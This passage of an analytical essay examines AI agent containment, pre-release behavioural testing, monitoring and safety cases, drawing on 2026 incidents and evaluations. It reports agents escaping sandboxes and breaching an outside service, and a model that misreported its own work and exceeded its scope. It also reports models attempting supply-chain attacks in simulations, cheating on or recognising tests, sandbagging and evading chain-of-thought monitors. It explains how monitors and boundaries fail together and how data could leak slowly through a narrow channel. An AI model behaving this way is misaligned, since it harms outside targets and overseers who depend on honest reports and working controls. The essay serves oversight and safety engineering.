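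The opposite reading is that no boundary is reliable against models this capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, concludes that containers do not provide containment because kernels have flaws. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) approvingly quotes an account of a 2026 test in which a capable hacking model often defeated ordinary virtual machines. The tester judged them inadequate, mainly because they expose too much software to attack. That reason supports using a boundary that exposes much less software, such as the minimal hypervisor that Guillotine proposes, rather than no boundary.

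The events of July also give this reading some support. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours later. If a sandbox counts as "proper" only when it has no undiscovered flaws, the first reading is true by definition but of little use to anyone building a sandbox.

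Stronger sandboxes would not stop agents from messaging each other either, because a sandbox can close only the channels that an agent does not need. OpenAI notes that the agents built their first message board using only the access it had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that agents in separate sandboxes changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared place. He warns that if personal agents could do the same through email or shared documents, they would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next.

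The first reading explains the July attack better. An agent with full control of its virtual machine still could not connect to the internet directly, so removing the shared service would have closed the main route the agents are known to have used. It is unknown whether they would have found another, and a rerun is unlikely because OpenAI has locked away the research model. The second reading is more useful for planning, because a company cannot know in advance which of its services contains the next flaw. It can still reduce the number of services agents can reach and separate the ones that remain.

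Events since then have not settled the dispute. In late September, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The company had already begun hardening its research systems when this happened. Green also reports that Anthropic and Google have had their own incidents, and that outside investigators keep finding traces of agent activity on public websites.

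OpenAI's position on its products falls between the two readings. *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes limits on file and network access that prevent a large class of bad behaviour, but warns that an agent could still do harm within them. For example, the agent might alter a file it has permission to edit, and the user's software might later run that file outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on training to make the agent use such permissions as the user intends.

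## A model release stopped by behavioural tests

Training an agent to use its permissions as the user intends is useful only if someone can check that it worked, which a sandbox cannot do. OpenAI checks this with behavioural tests before releasing a model. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October but shelved it because of these tests.

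*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users what work it had done.

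The model had also improved by becoming less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. The two aims conflict because an agent that keeps going when a download fails may also keep going when an access control blocks it.

Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations. The failure rates, number of runs and pass mark are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell. OpenAI gave up a flagship launch on the eve of its developer conference, which is some evidence that the shortfall was real. But the company also had reason to appear careful, because it had just paused training after an agent got around its network restrictions.

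### Why no kernel rule could have given this warning

Before release, a kernel can check system calls only from runs that somebody has set up, and using those runs to learn how a model behaves is behavioural evaluation. The kernel's log can help, because it is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own report, but the log alone would not have revealed either fault.

Suppose the tidying agent reports that it ran all the tests when it ran none. The policy permits every system call it made, including the one that sent the report. The kernel log shows that no test program started, but a grader has to compare the log with the report to detect the deception. The grader also needs the user's request to judge whether a login to a second server was within scope.

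An administrator could forbid the second server and count the refused attempts. A rising count might show that a new model tries to exceed its limits more often than the old one. But the administrator would have to think of the right rule in advance, and in ordinary use the count would come from customers' work after the release. The two models would also have done different jobs, whereas an evaluation can give both the same tasks under the same conditions.

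### Simulated attacks on outsiders

On the day the *Journal*'s report appeared, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release. AISI had tested before release whether the model would attack targets outside its task. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test.

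The test grew partly out of a real incident. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

In the new test, the model has to break into a listed set of machines. It starts with a summary of earlier attempts, which all failed, and appears to have internet access that nobody meant to give it. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5, invents the replies to the tested model's tool calls, so no real system is affected. A language model wrote 100 scenarios using guidance on which situations were likely to produce the behaviour. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

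The most serious outcome was an attempted supply-chain attack, which harms a target through software that the target depends on. In these runs, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project outside the challenge. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. The count includes attempts that the project's simulated maintainer blocked, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the attacks as completed. Some runs ended before the model reached the point of trying, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

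The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." On the 10 scenarios that had most often produced attacks in early testing, this reduced the most serious outcome from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

On the same 10 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, while the two older models never asked. The harness answered each request with a standard message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra treated this message as permission, sometimes after noting in its chain of thought that the message was probably automated.

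### What a rate of 29 per cent tells a deployer

The rate applies to hard hacking tasks that have already gone badly, with a major safeguard switched off. To turn it into a forecast, a deployer also needs the share of real jobs that resemble those tasks. If *N* is the number of jobs, *s* the share that resemble the test, *a* the attack rate and *b* the share of attempts that other controls stop, then

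expected successful attacks = *N* × *s* × *a* × (1 − *b*).

If an office gave the model 100,000 jobs and one in 10,000 resembled the test, the model would get 10 risky jobs and attempt about 3 attacks. At a security company where one job in 100 resembled the test, the same number of jobs would include 1,000 risky ones and lead to about 292 attempted attacks. Both shares are invented. The test does not measure the true share, *s*, which matters far more here than any error in the 29.2 per cent.

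Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between the two models. If all the runs were independent, it would be about 4 percentage points either way. Five runs of one scenario are likely to resemble each other, and if they always had the same outcome, the error would be about 9 points.

The design of the test matters more. GPT-6 Astra's system card reports an earlier version of the test, in which the model carried out attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). Souly and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic and improved their measurements, and the rate rose to 29 per cent.

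Other tests rank the two models in the opposite order. The table compares AISI's result with several from OpenAI's system card.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by the automatic reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or an access limit | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted service outside a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
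| Caused an unwanted outcome in office software, with instructions on when to ask the user | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsified labels in a research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The planted-service test and AISI's test both give the model a hacking task that it is likely to fail, offer a tempting route outside the task and run without cyber classifiers. Despite these similarities, GPT-6 Astra appears far safer than its predecessor in one and far more dangerous in the other. A deployer who had only the first result would have wrongly predicted the second.

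AISI's result is therefore more useful for choosing controls than for predicting the number of attacks. A deployer can state the scope explicitly in one sentence. The harness should not answer a request for permission with a general instruction to carry on. Even with the scope stated, 4 of 49 runs included an attack, so work of this kind also needs a network boundary that the agent cannot cross.

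### What a clean score proves

Two of GPT-6 Astra's scores in the table are zero. A score of zero does not mean that the failure rate is zero, because a rare failure may simply not occur during the test. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

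(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. A model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such 1,000-run tests. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, 100,000 uses would produce about 300 failures.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
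|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 300 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | About 15 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 1 |

The calculation also assumes that every use resembles the test, and a small difference can change the result considerably. In Apollo's labelling task, GPT-6 Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false labels would cause. That gives an upper bound of 15 failures in 100,000 uses. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, the model falsified labels 17 times, or 170 in 100,000. A developer who tested only the version with the explanation would have a bound far below the failure rate in the version without it.

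A test set can also contain less variety than its size suggests. If 1,000 runs consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times, and each scenario always produces the same result, the tester effectively has 20 observations. The upper bound then rises from 0.3 to about 14 per cent, and repeating the same scenarios more times would not lower it.

Unfamiliar uses weaken the bound further. Suppose 99 per cent of real use resembles the test and the other 1 per cent is unlike anything in it. In 100,000 uses, the test result is consistent with up to 297 failures among the 99,000 familiar ones. It sets no limit on failures among the other 1,000, which could all fail, bringing the total to as many as 1,297.

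### Models that recognise a test

A test that closely resembles real use can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that signs of evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness reduced covert misbehaviour, so a model could score better on tests without behaving better in real use.

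In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, against 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because of this awareness of possible testing and partly because Apollo had only three days for the tests.

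Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise fails at its normal rate. If it recognises 50.6 per cent of tests, only 494 of 1,000 clean runs are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate doubles to about 0.6 per cent. That correction would be manageable, but the 50.6 per cent counts only the tests that the model said it recognised. If it recognised every test without always saying so, the clean runs would provide no information about its behaviour in use.

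Awareness could also make a score look worse. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that its surroundings were artificial. If it would not attack real targets, the score of 29.2 per cent is too high. Souly and colleagues accept that awareness may have contributed to the attacks, but they are still concerned because the model often attacked targets when it was unsure whether they were real, including some that it had earlier described as probably real.

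The stated reason may also have been an excuse. In one run, the model claimed that a file's fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it actually had the correct 64. In earlier incidents, other companies' models described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it. Obvious flaws in the simulation are also a less likely explanation because the rate was higher in the more realistic version of AISI's test, although the researchers changed other things at the same time.

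### How to score a model that cheats

Testers may agree on what a model did but disagree on how to score it. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimates ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

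A model may find the expected answer in the test files and submit it. Counting this as a failure can understate the ability of a model that often cheats, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do.

Whether to count cheating as failure depends on the purpose of the score. A company that wants to know how much honest work it can delegate should count it as failure. Someone designing a sandbox should also consider the successful cheats, because they show what the model can achieve when it ignores the rules. Reporting cheating separately would serve both and add evidence about whether the model stays within its authorised scope. AISI faces the same problem as METR, and announced in July that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

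Cheating can raise a capability score, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, can lower it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without specialised monitors detecting it when researchers told it to. A low score on a dangerous skill is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, although the finding does not show that the model sandbags unprompted.

### Real tasks, outside testers and internal activity

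Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, which produced 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, works as follows:

1. OpenAI takes a past task from its employees' use of Codex and keeps the conversation up to the final turn.
2. The new model produces that turn, using the normal harness and system prompt.
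3. Another model simulates the tools and can run code in a reconstruction of the original workspace.
4. A monitor grades the result for misaligned behaviour.

To test how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI gave a judge model the original record and the simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated record 42.6 per cent of the time; a rate of 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic.

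GPT-6 Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, so spoken awareness does not explain the difference. The 34 flags correspond to about 63 in 100,000 turns, with a plausible range of 43 to 88. For a company with similar work, this rate is more informative than a clean score on a few invented tasks.

However, the method can miss problems that build up over days of work, like those OpenAI found in its long-running model, because it replaces only the last turn of a conversation that other models helped to produce. OpenAI also warns that behaviour in internal coding is not a direct guide to how customers' agents will behave.

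Outside evaluators help because they have different ideas about what to test. OpenAI's own tests pointed to a clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found an important exception. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. Apollo could read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's awareness with GPT-5.5's instead. AISI's test covers one kind of misconduct, which AISI knew about from earlier incidents. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that finding new kinds of failure is still an "urgent and open technical question".

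An outside warning does not necessarily stop a release either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with cyber classifiers and misalignment monitoring in place, even though the system card included the earlier AISI result of attacks in 12 per cent of runs.

Examining a model's internal activity could help when the model recognises a test but does not say so. Researchers could look for a pattern in its intermediate values that appears when it recognises a test, suppress that pattern and run the same tasks again. If failures increased, the original score would have depended on the model's awareness of the test. If nothing changed, the result would be hard to interpret, because the researchers might have found the wrong pattern. OpenAI lists monitoring internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating as the chain of thought becomes less informative.

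### How system cards qualify their conclusions

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to the AI publication Transformer. The system card makes the narrower claim that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting. The card now also notes, beside the zero in the planted-service test, that the test covered only two services during unusually hard challenges, so it gives limited evidence about other tasks.

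The card also reports how many runs graded as aligned might have passed for the wrong reason. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for runs in which the model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A monitor searches for this in the runs graded as aligned. This usefully supplements the pass rate, but it relies on another model's reading of the chain of thought, which OpenAI accepts cannot prove what caused the behaviour.

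The next Astra model to reach customers was GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares its performance with that of GPT-6 Astra, the previous version on sale. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the new model's system card, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. However, the card also reports that the new model is more likely to omit known obstacles when it describes its work, shows more signs of evaluation awareness and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

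The omissions resemble one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which also reported unreliably on its own work. OpenAI may have reduced the problem enough to meet its standard, or it may have weighed it differently this time. Outsiders cannot tell which unless OpenAI publishes its pass mark and the shelved model's results.

thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations become more misleading as models improve. This follows if awareness makes models behave better in tests, as the 2025 experiment suggested. AISI's simulations leave open the opposite effect, in which a model misbehaves because it believes nothing is real. In both cases, the same score is weaker evidence when it comes from a model that recognises more of its tests.

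## Safety cases that combine containment, monitoring and evaluation

If test scores become weaker evidence as models recognise more tests, a developer also needs other evidence and an argument that connects all of it. Safety engineers call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed using safety cases for the most advanced AI systems.

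OpenAI took up the idea in late September 2026 in a statement titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company proposed that developers write a safety case before a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The case would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Some of the proposal came from rules OpenAI had adopted six weeks earlier.

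### The 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It now required stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes. It also added network controls designed so that an agent that compromises one program or supporting service cannot reach the internet through that compromise alone.

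The August rules also introduced the layered monitoring described earlier, in which classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Under the August rule, these teams are "expected to pause the activity" themselves unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the process is "immediately halted", which is stronger than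 OpenAI's wording.

Even so, the new rule requires a pause when staff are unsure. In June, before the rule, staff looked into an alert about the hacking test and let the run continue.

A pause prevents harm only if

time to alert + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm.

OpenAI replayed the July incident with its newer monitors, and Business Today reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. Even if deciding how to respond had taken another half hour, there would have been plenty of time to act before the breach. But an agent that already has a customer's record and an open connection can send the record in under a second, so only a limit already in place can stop it.

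The rule was tested in practice on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. The alert came quickly and a reviewer acknowledged it, but NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff did not manually shut down the run until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

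*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central stop mechanism that OpenAI introduced in November. Each research job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks this number with Control Room before producing output. Once someone orders a stop, output for that job ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software rejects all requests. OpenAI put the check in this software rather than in researchers' own code, which varies and changes often and is therefore a poor place for a critical safeguard.

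Control Room shortens only the last of the three times, and it stops only the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job may continue running. A script the agent had already started could therefore still send data unless the network blocked it.

### What a developer must show before a training run

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the practices that OpenAI recommends for each part of the case.

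| Part of the case | What the developer must show | Recommended evidence and practices |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training does not reward misconduct | Agents and people review the training tasks; graders penalise cheating; staff track whether the model recognises tests and set thresholds that block the run |
| Containment | The model cannot leave its environment | Copies of the model saved during training attack the sandbox, the infrastructure behind it and every service the model could reach |
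| Monitoring | Staff or software can stop misconduct before it causes serious harm | A live monitor tuned to miss very little, alerts to a person on call and an automatic pause |

The alignment part responds to OpenAI's discovery, after July, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for similar behaviour. OpenAI also recommends hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, so that training does not spoil the evidence that the monitoring part of the case depends on.

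A sandbox that withstood attacks by last year's model may fail against one that is still improving during the run, so testing it only at the start is not enough. OpenAI also wants developers to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. This helps investigators afterwards, but if an agent can falsify an entry before it is stored, the storage will preserve the false version.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to real work. It also concludes that frontier training should take place without live internet access.

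OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs an agent.

### Who checks the argument

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes the proposed review. Several senior managers, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, examine the case, and each can veto the run. The managers responsible for the run also answer for the quality of the case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The automatic pause alone would not have helped on 20 September,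 because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

All of these reviewers work for the company that wants the model. The research lead has a particular interest in the run going ahead, although the head of safety's separate veto limits the effect. The thezvi post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff. OpenAI's guidelines provide for recorded dissents, including pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how.

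thezvi also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a control prevented it. This would be a useful change. If only successful escapes count, a strong sandbox can hide a decline in the model's behaviour until the sandbox fails.

Above the managers, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of its foundation's board. The company writes that its decisions "may" go to the advisory group, which is weaker than a requirement. Outside checks are still being planned. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to form a standards body by early 2027.

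By 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive and president had also proposed that every company show adequate safeguards before its models cross set capability thresholds. They did not specify who would enforce this. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published scores come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

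### A safety case for customer records

Suppose a wholesaler's agent reads customers' orders, plans deliveries and emails suppliers to restock. The wholesaler wants to claim that the agent cannot send customer records outside the company.

The company first has to define its terms. "Customer record" should cover paraphrases of database entries as well as exact copies, and "outside" should include a stranger's account on a service the company uses. The case should also list its assumptions, such as that the processor and hypervisor work correctly. The company can then divide the claim into smaller ones and ask which layer could support each.

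| Sub-claim | Layer able to support it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All the agent's traffic passes through one gateway | Hypervisor and network | A list of every route out, including shared services, and tests of each |
| The running gateway is the one the company reviewed | Trusted hardware | An attestation covering its code and settings |
| The gateway delivers only to approved accounts | Authorisation rules | Attempts to reach strangers' accounts on approved services |
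| The agent seldom tries to evade these limits | Behavioural evaluation | An upper bound on the failure rate in realistic tasks |
| Staff stop an agent that keeps probing before it finds a gap | Trajectory monitor and stop mechanism | Timed drills with planted misconduct |
| **No permitted email reveals anything from a customer record** | **No layer settles this** | Filters, a reviewing model and sample tests, all of which can miss cases |

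Evidence about routes, gateway code and approved accounts can support a claim that the agent cannot complete a prohibited action, provided the assumptions hold, while behavioural evaluation can support only the weaker claim that it seldom attempts one. A low rate of attempts still helps because the other layers have less to stop, but it would not justify leaving out the gateway.

The sub-claim about permitted emails fails because the agent has to write to suppliers outside the company. A message asking for 40 wheelchairs in Leeds by Friday might be an ordinary order, or it might reveal which clinic is expanding, depending on what the supplier already knows. A filter can block names and phone numbers but not every paraphrase. A label such as ActPlane's would mark the agent as soon as it read an order, and a strict rule would then block all its email.

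The company could change the design so that an agent with no outside connection reads the orders and passes only a product code and a quantity to a separate program, which fills in a standard purchase form. This would still leave a narrow channel for leaking data. A quantity from 1 to 1,000 can encode three digits, so a malicious agent could pass a ten-digit phone number to a cooperating supplier in four orders. Limits on quantities would slow the leak further, but the company would still have to write that the agent "can leak only slowly" instead of "cannot leak".

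### How the misses of two layers combine

A safety case often relies on several imperfect layers, and it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a monitor misses 17 per cent of harmful acts, as Anthropic's automatic reviewer did in 52 real cases, and that a boundary misses 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.17 × 0.10 = 0.017, or 1.7 per cent.

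The second number in the product should really be the share of the *monitor's misses* that the boundary also misses. It equals 10 per cent only if the failures are independent. If the boundary misses half of what the monitor misses, the result is

0.17 × 0.50 = 0.085, or 8.5 per cent.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 harmful acts under different amounts of overlap.

| Overlap | Missed by the monitor | Missed by the boundary | Missed by both |
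|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 170 | 100 | 17 |
| Boundary misses half of the monitor's misses | 170 | 100 | 85 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 170 | 100 | 100 |

With 10 harmful acts a year, there would be about one leak every six years if the layers failed independently, and about one every 14 months at the 8.5 per cent rate. Each layer performs the same in all three rows when tested alone, so a company that tests its monitor and its boundary separately cannot tell which row applies.

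The company could check with fairly little effort whether the two layers fail independently, by collecting acts that the monitor missed and trying them against the boundary. Out of 20 such acts, the boundary should miss about 2 if the failures are independent and about 10 if it misses half of what the monitor misses. The company can then work on the acts that both layers miss. In the middle row, the monitor catches only 15 of the acts that the boundary misses, so fixing those 15 would lower the boundary's miss rate from 10 to 8.5 per cent without preventing any leaks.

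Finding harmful acts that the monitor missed also takes effort. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI further reviews a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes its first screening. Three harmful acts in such a sample would suggest that about 60 had passed the screening. This estimate includes only harm that the later review recognises, and it excludes frontier training runs and internal coding, which skip the first screening.

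### Why failures coincide

Layers tend to fail together when they depend on the same thing. At the wholesaler, one administrator's password might control both the gateway and the monitor. An agent that found the password could open the gateway and disable the monitor. If each had its own credentials, kept on different machines, the agent would have to obtain both sets.

Layers can also fail together without any break-in if they permit the same channel. Suppose the gateway allows the company's file-sharing service, and the monitor's instructions also list that service as safe. If the agent uses the service to share a customer file with a stranger's account, both layers let it through for the same reason. A third layer with the same list of permitted services would not help.

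The same people may also judge every alert. If the gateway and the monitor both alert one on-call person who has come to regard the warnings as noise, that person can wrongly dismiss two correct detections. Shared assumptions among reviewers are just as harmful. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that, before the September incident, some alerts had been discounted because the agent had not obtained the information it was trying to get. The agent's requests had still reached outside services. Anyone who applied that reasoning would have dismissed each of those alerts, however many monitors raised them.

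The monitoring system had also rated some of the earlier cases as less severe than OpenAI expected, so the monitor and the review of its alerts were weak in the same cases. OpenAI responded by blocking the route at two independent levels, either of which should be enough. This is the right aim, but the company would still need to check that a single account or configuration error cannot disable both.

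### What safety engineers would change

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the practice behind it. Researchers justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power, but Feakins and colleagues respond that this record supports safety cases for AI only if the methods carry over too.

One criticism of AI safety cases is that they usually concentrate on the decision to deploy and rely on tests of the finished model. An aircraft's safety depends on careful engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on test results. In established practice, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. A case written at the end of development can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

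They also find faults in the arguments themselves. For example, one published case goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no new cyber risk, without explaining why the evidence establishes the claim. At the wholesaler, a thousand blocked connections would be evidence about the gateway, but someone would still have to argue that the tests covered every route.

Feakins and colleagues propose starting with hazards, the possible sources of harm. The developer removes each hazard where possible, reduces the rest and records what remains. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. In Britain, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

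A hazard log keeps these decisions up to date. The wholesaler's entry for supplier emails would name the possible leak, the controls, the latest test results and the manager who accepted the remaining risk. If the wholesaler approved a new supplier or changed the agent's model, that manager would have to reopen the entry. The three authors recommend a graphical notation that shows the claim at the top, with sub-claims, arguments and evidence beneath it, so that a reviewer can find a missing step.

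OpenAI's September statement, published six months after Feakins and colleagues' paper, addresses part of their criticism by starting with training tasks and rewards. But they also oppose dividing a model's life into separate pieces, as a case for training alone does, because choices made in training affect the hazards in use. OpenAI's November account covers research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage, but this is still not one continuous case.

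The proposals by Feakins and colleagues do not remove the difficulty of measuring a model's behaviour. As an example of risk reduction, they cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Those rates come from tests that the model may have recognised as tests. The "reasonably practicable" standard is also easier to apply to a leak of customer records than to a catastrophe, because nobody can estimate a catastrophe's probability or put a sensible figure on the loss. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be difficult to apply to frontier AI and that the field lacks the industry standards that other safety cases rely on.

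### Costs in usefulness, delay and false alarms

At the wholesaler, replacing email with a standard purchase form would prevent most leaks, but the agent could no longer ask suppliers about substitute products, so an employee would have to. The company should probably accept this restriction if such questions come up once a month, but if they come up in every second order, it loses much of the reason for using the agent.

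OpenAI has mostly lost time and computing power. After the two-week pause in August, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days because of the September incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that many other jobs had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first because the restrictions were delaying that work too.

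OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it covers. eWeek overstates this by equating it with a fifth of a computing cluster. Even if a cluster ran only monitored inference, 100 units of work would need 20 units of monitoring, or a sixth of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out how much computing monitoring uses in total.

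False alarms add to the delay, especially under the 30-minute rule. Suppose the monitors raise 50 false high-priority alerts a week and staff can rule out 40 of them in time. The other 10 pause runs that were behaving properly. If each pause lasts four hours, 40 hours of running time are lost each week. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room stops a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

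Staff can reduce the time lost to alerts by investigating faster or by raising the alert threshold, but a higher threshold misses more real misconduct. They can also dismiss alerts more readily, which saves running time immediately and looks like an improvement until a dismissed alert turns out to be real. A reviewer who did not work on the run could recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts, so that the safety case includes a measured error rate for the staff as well as the software.
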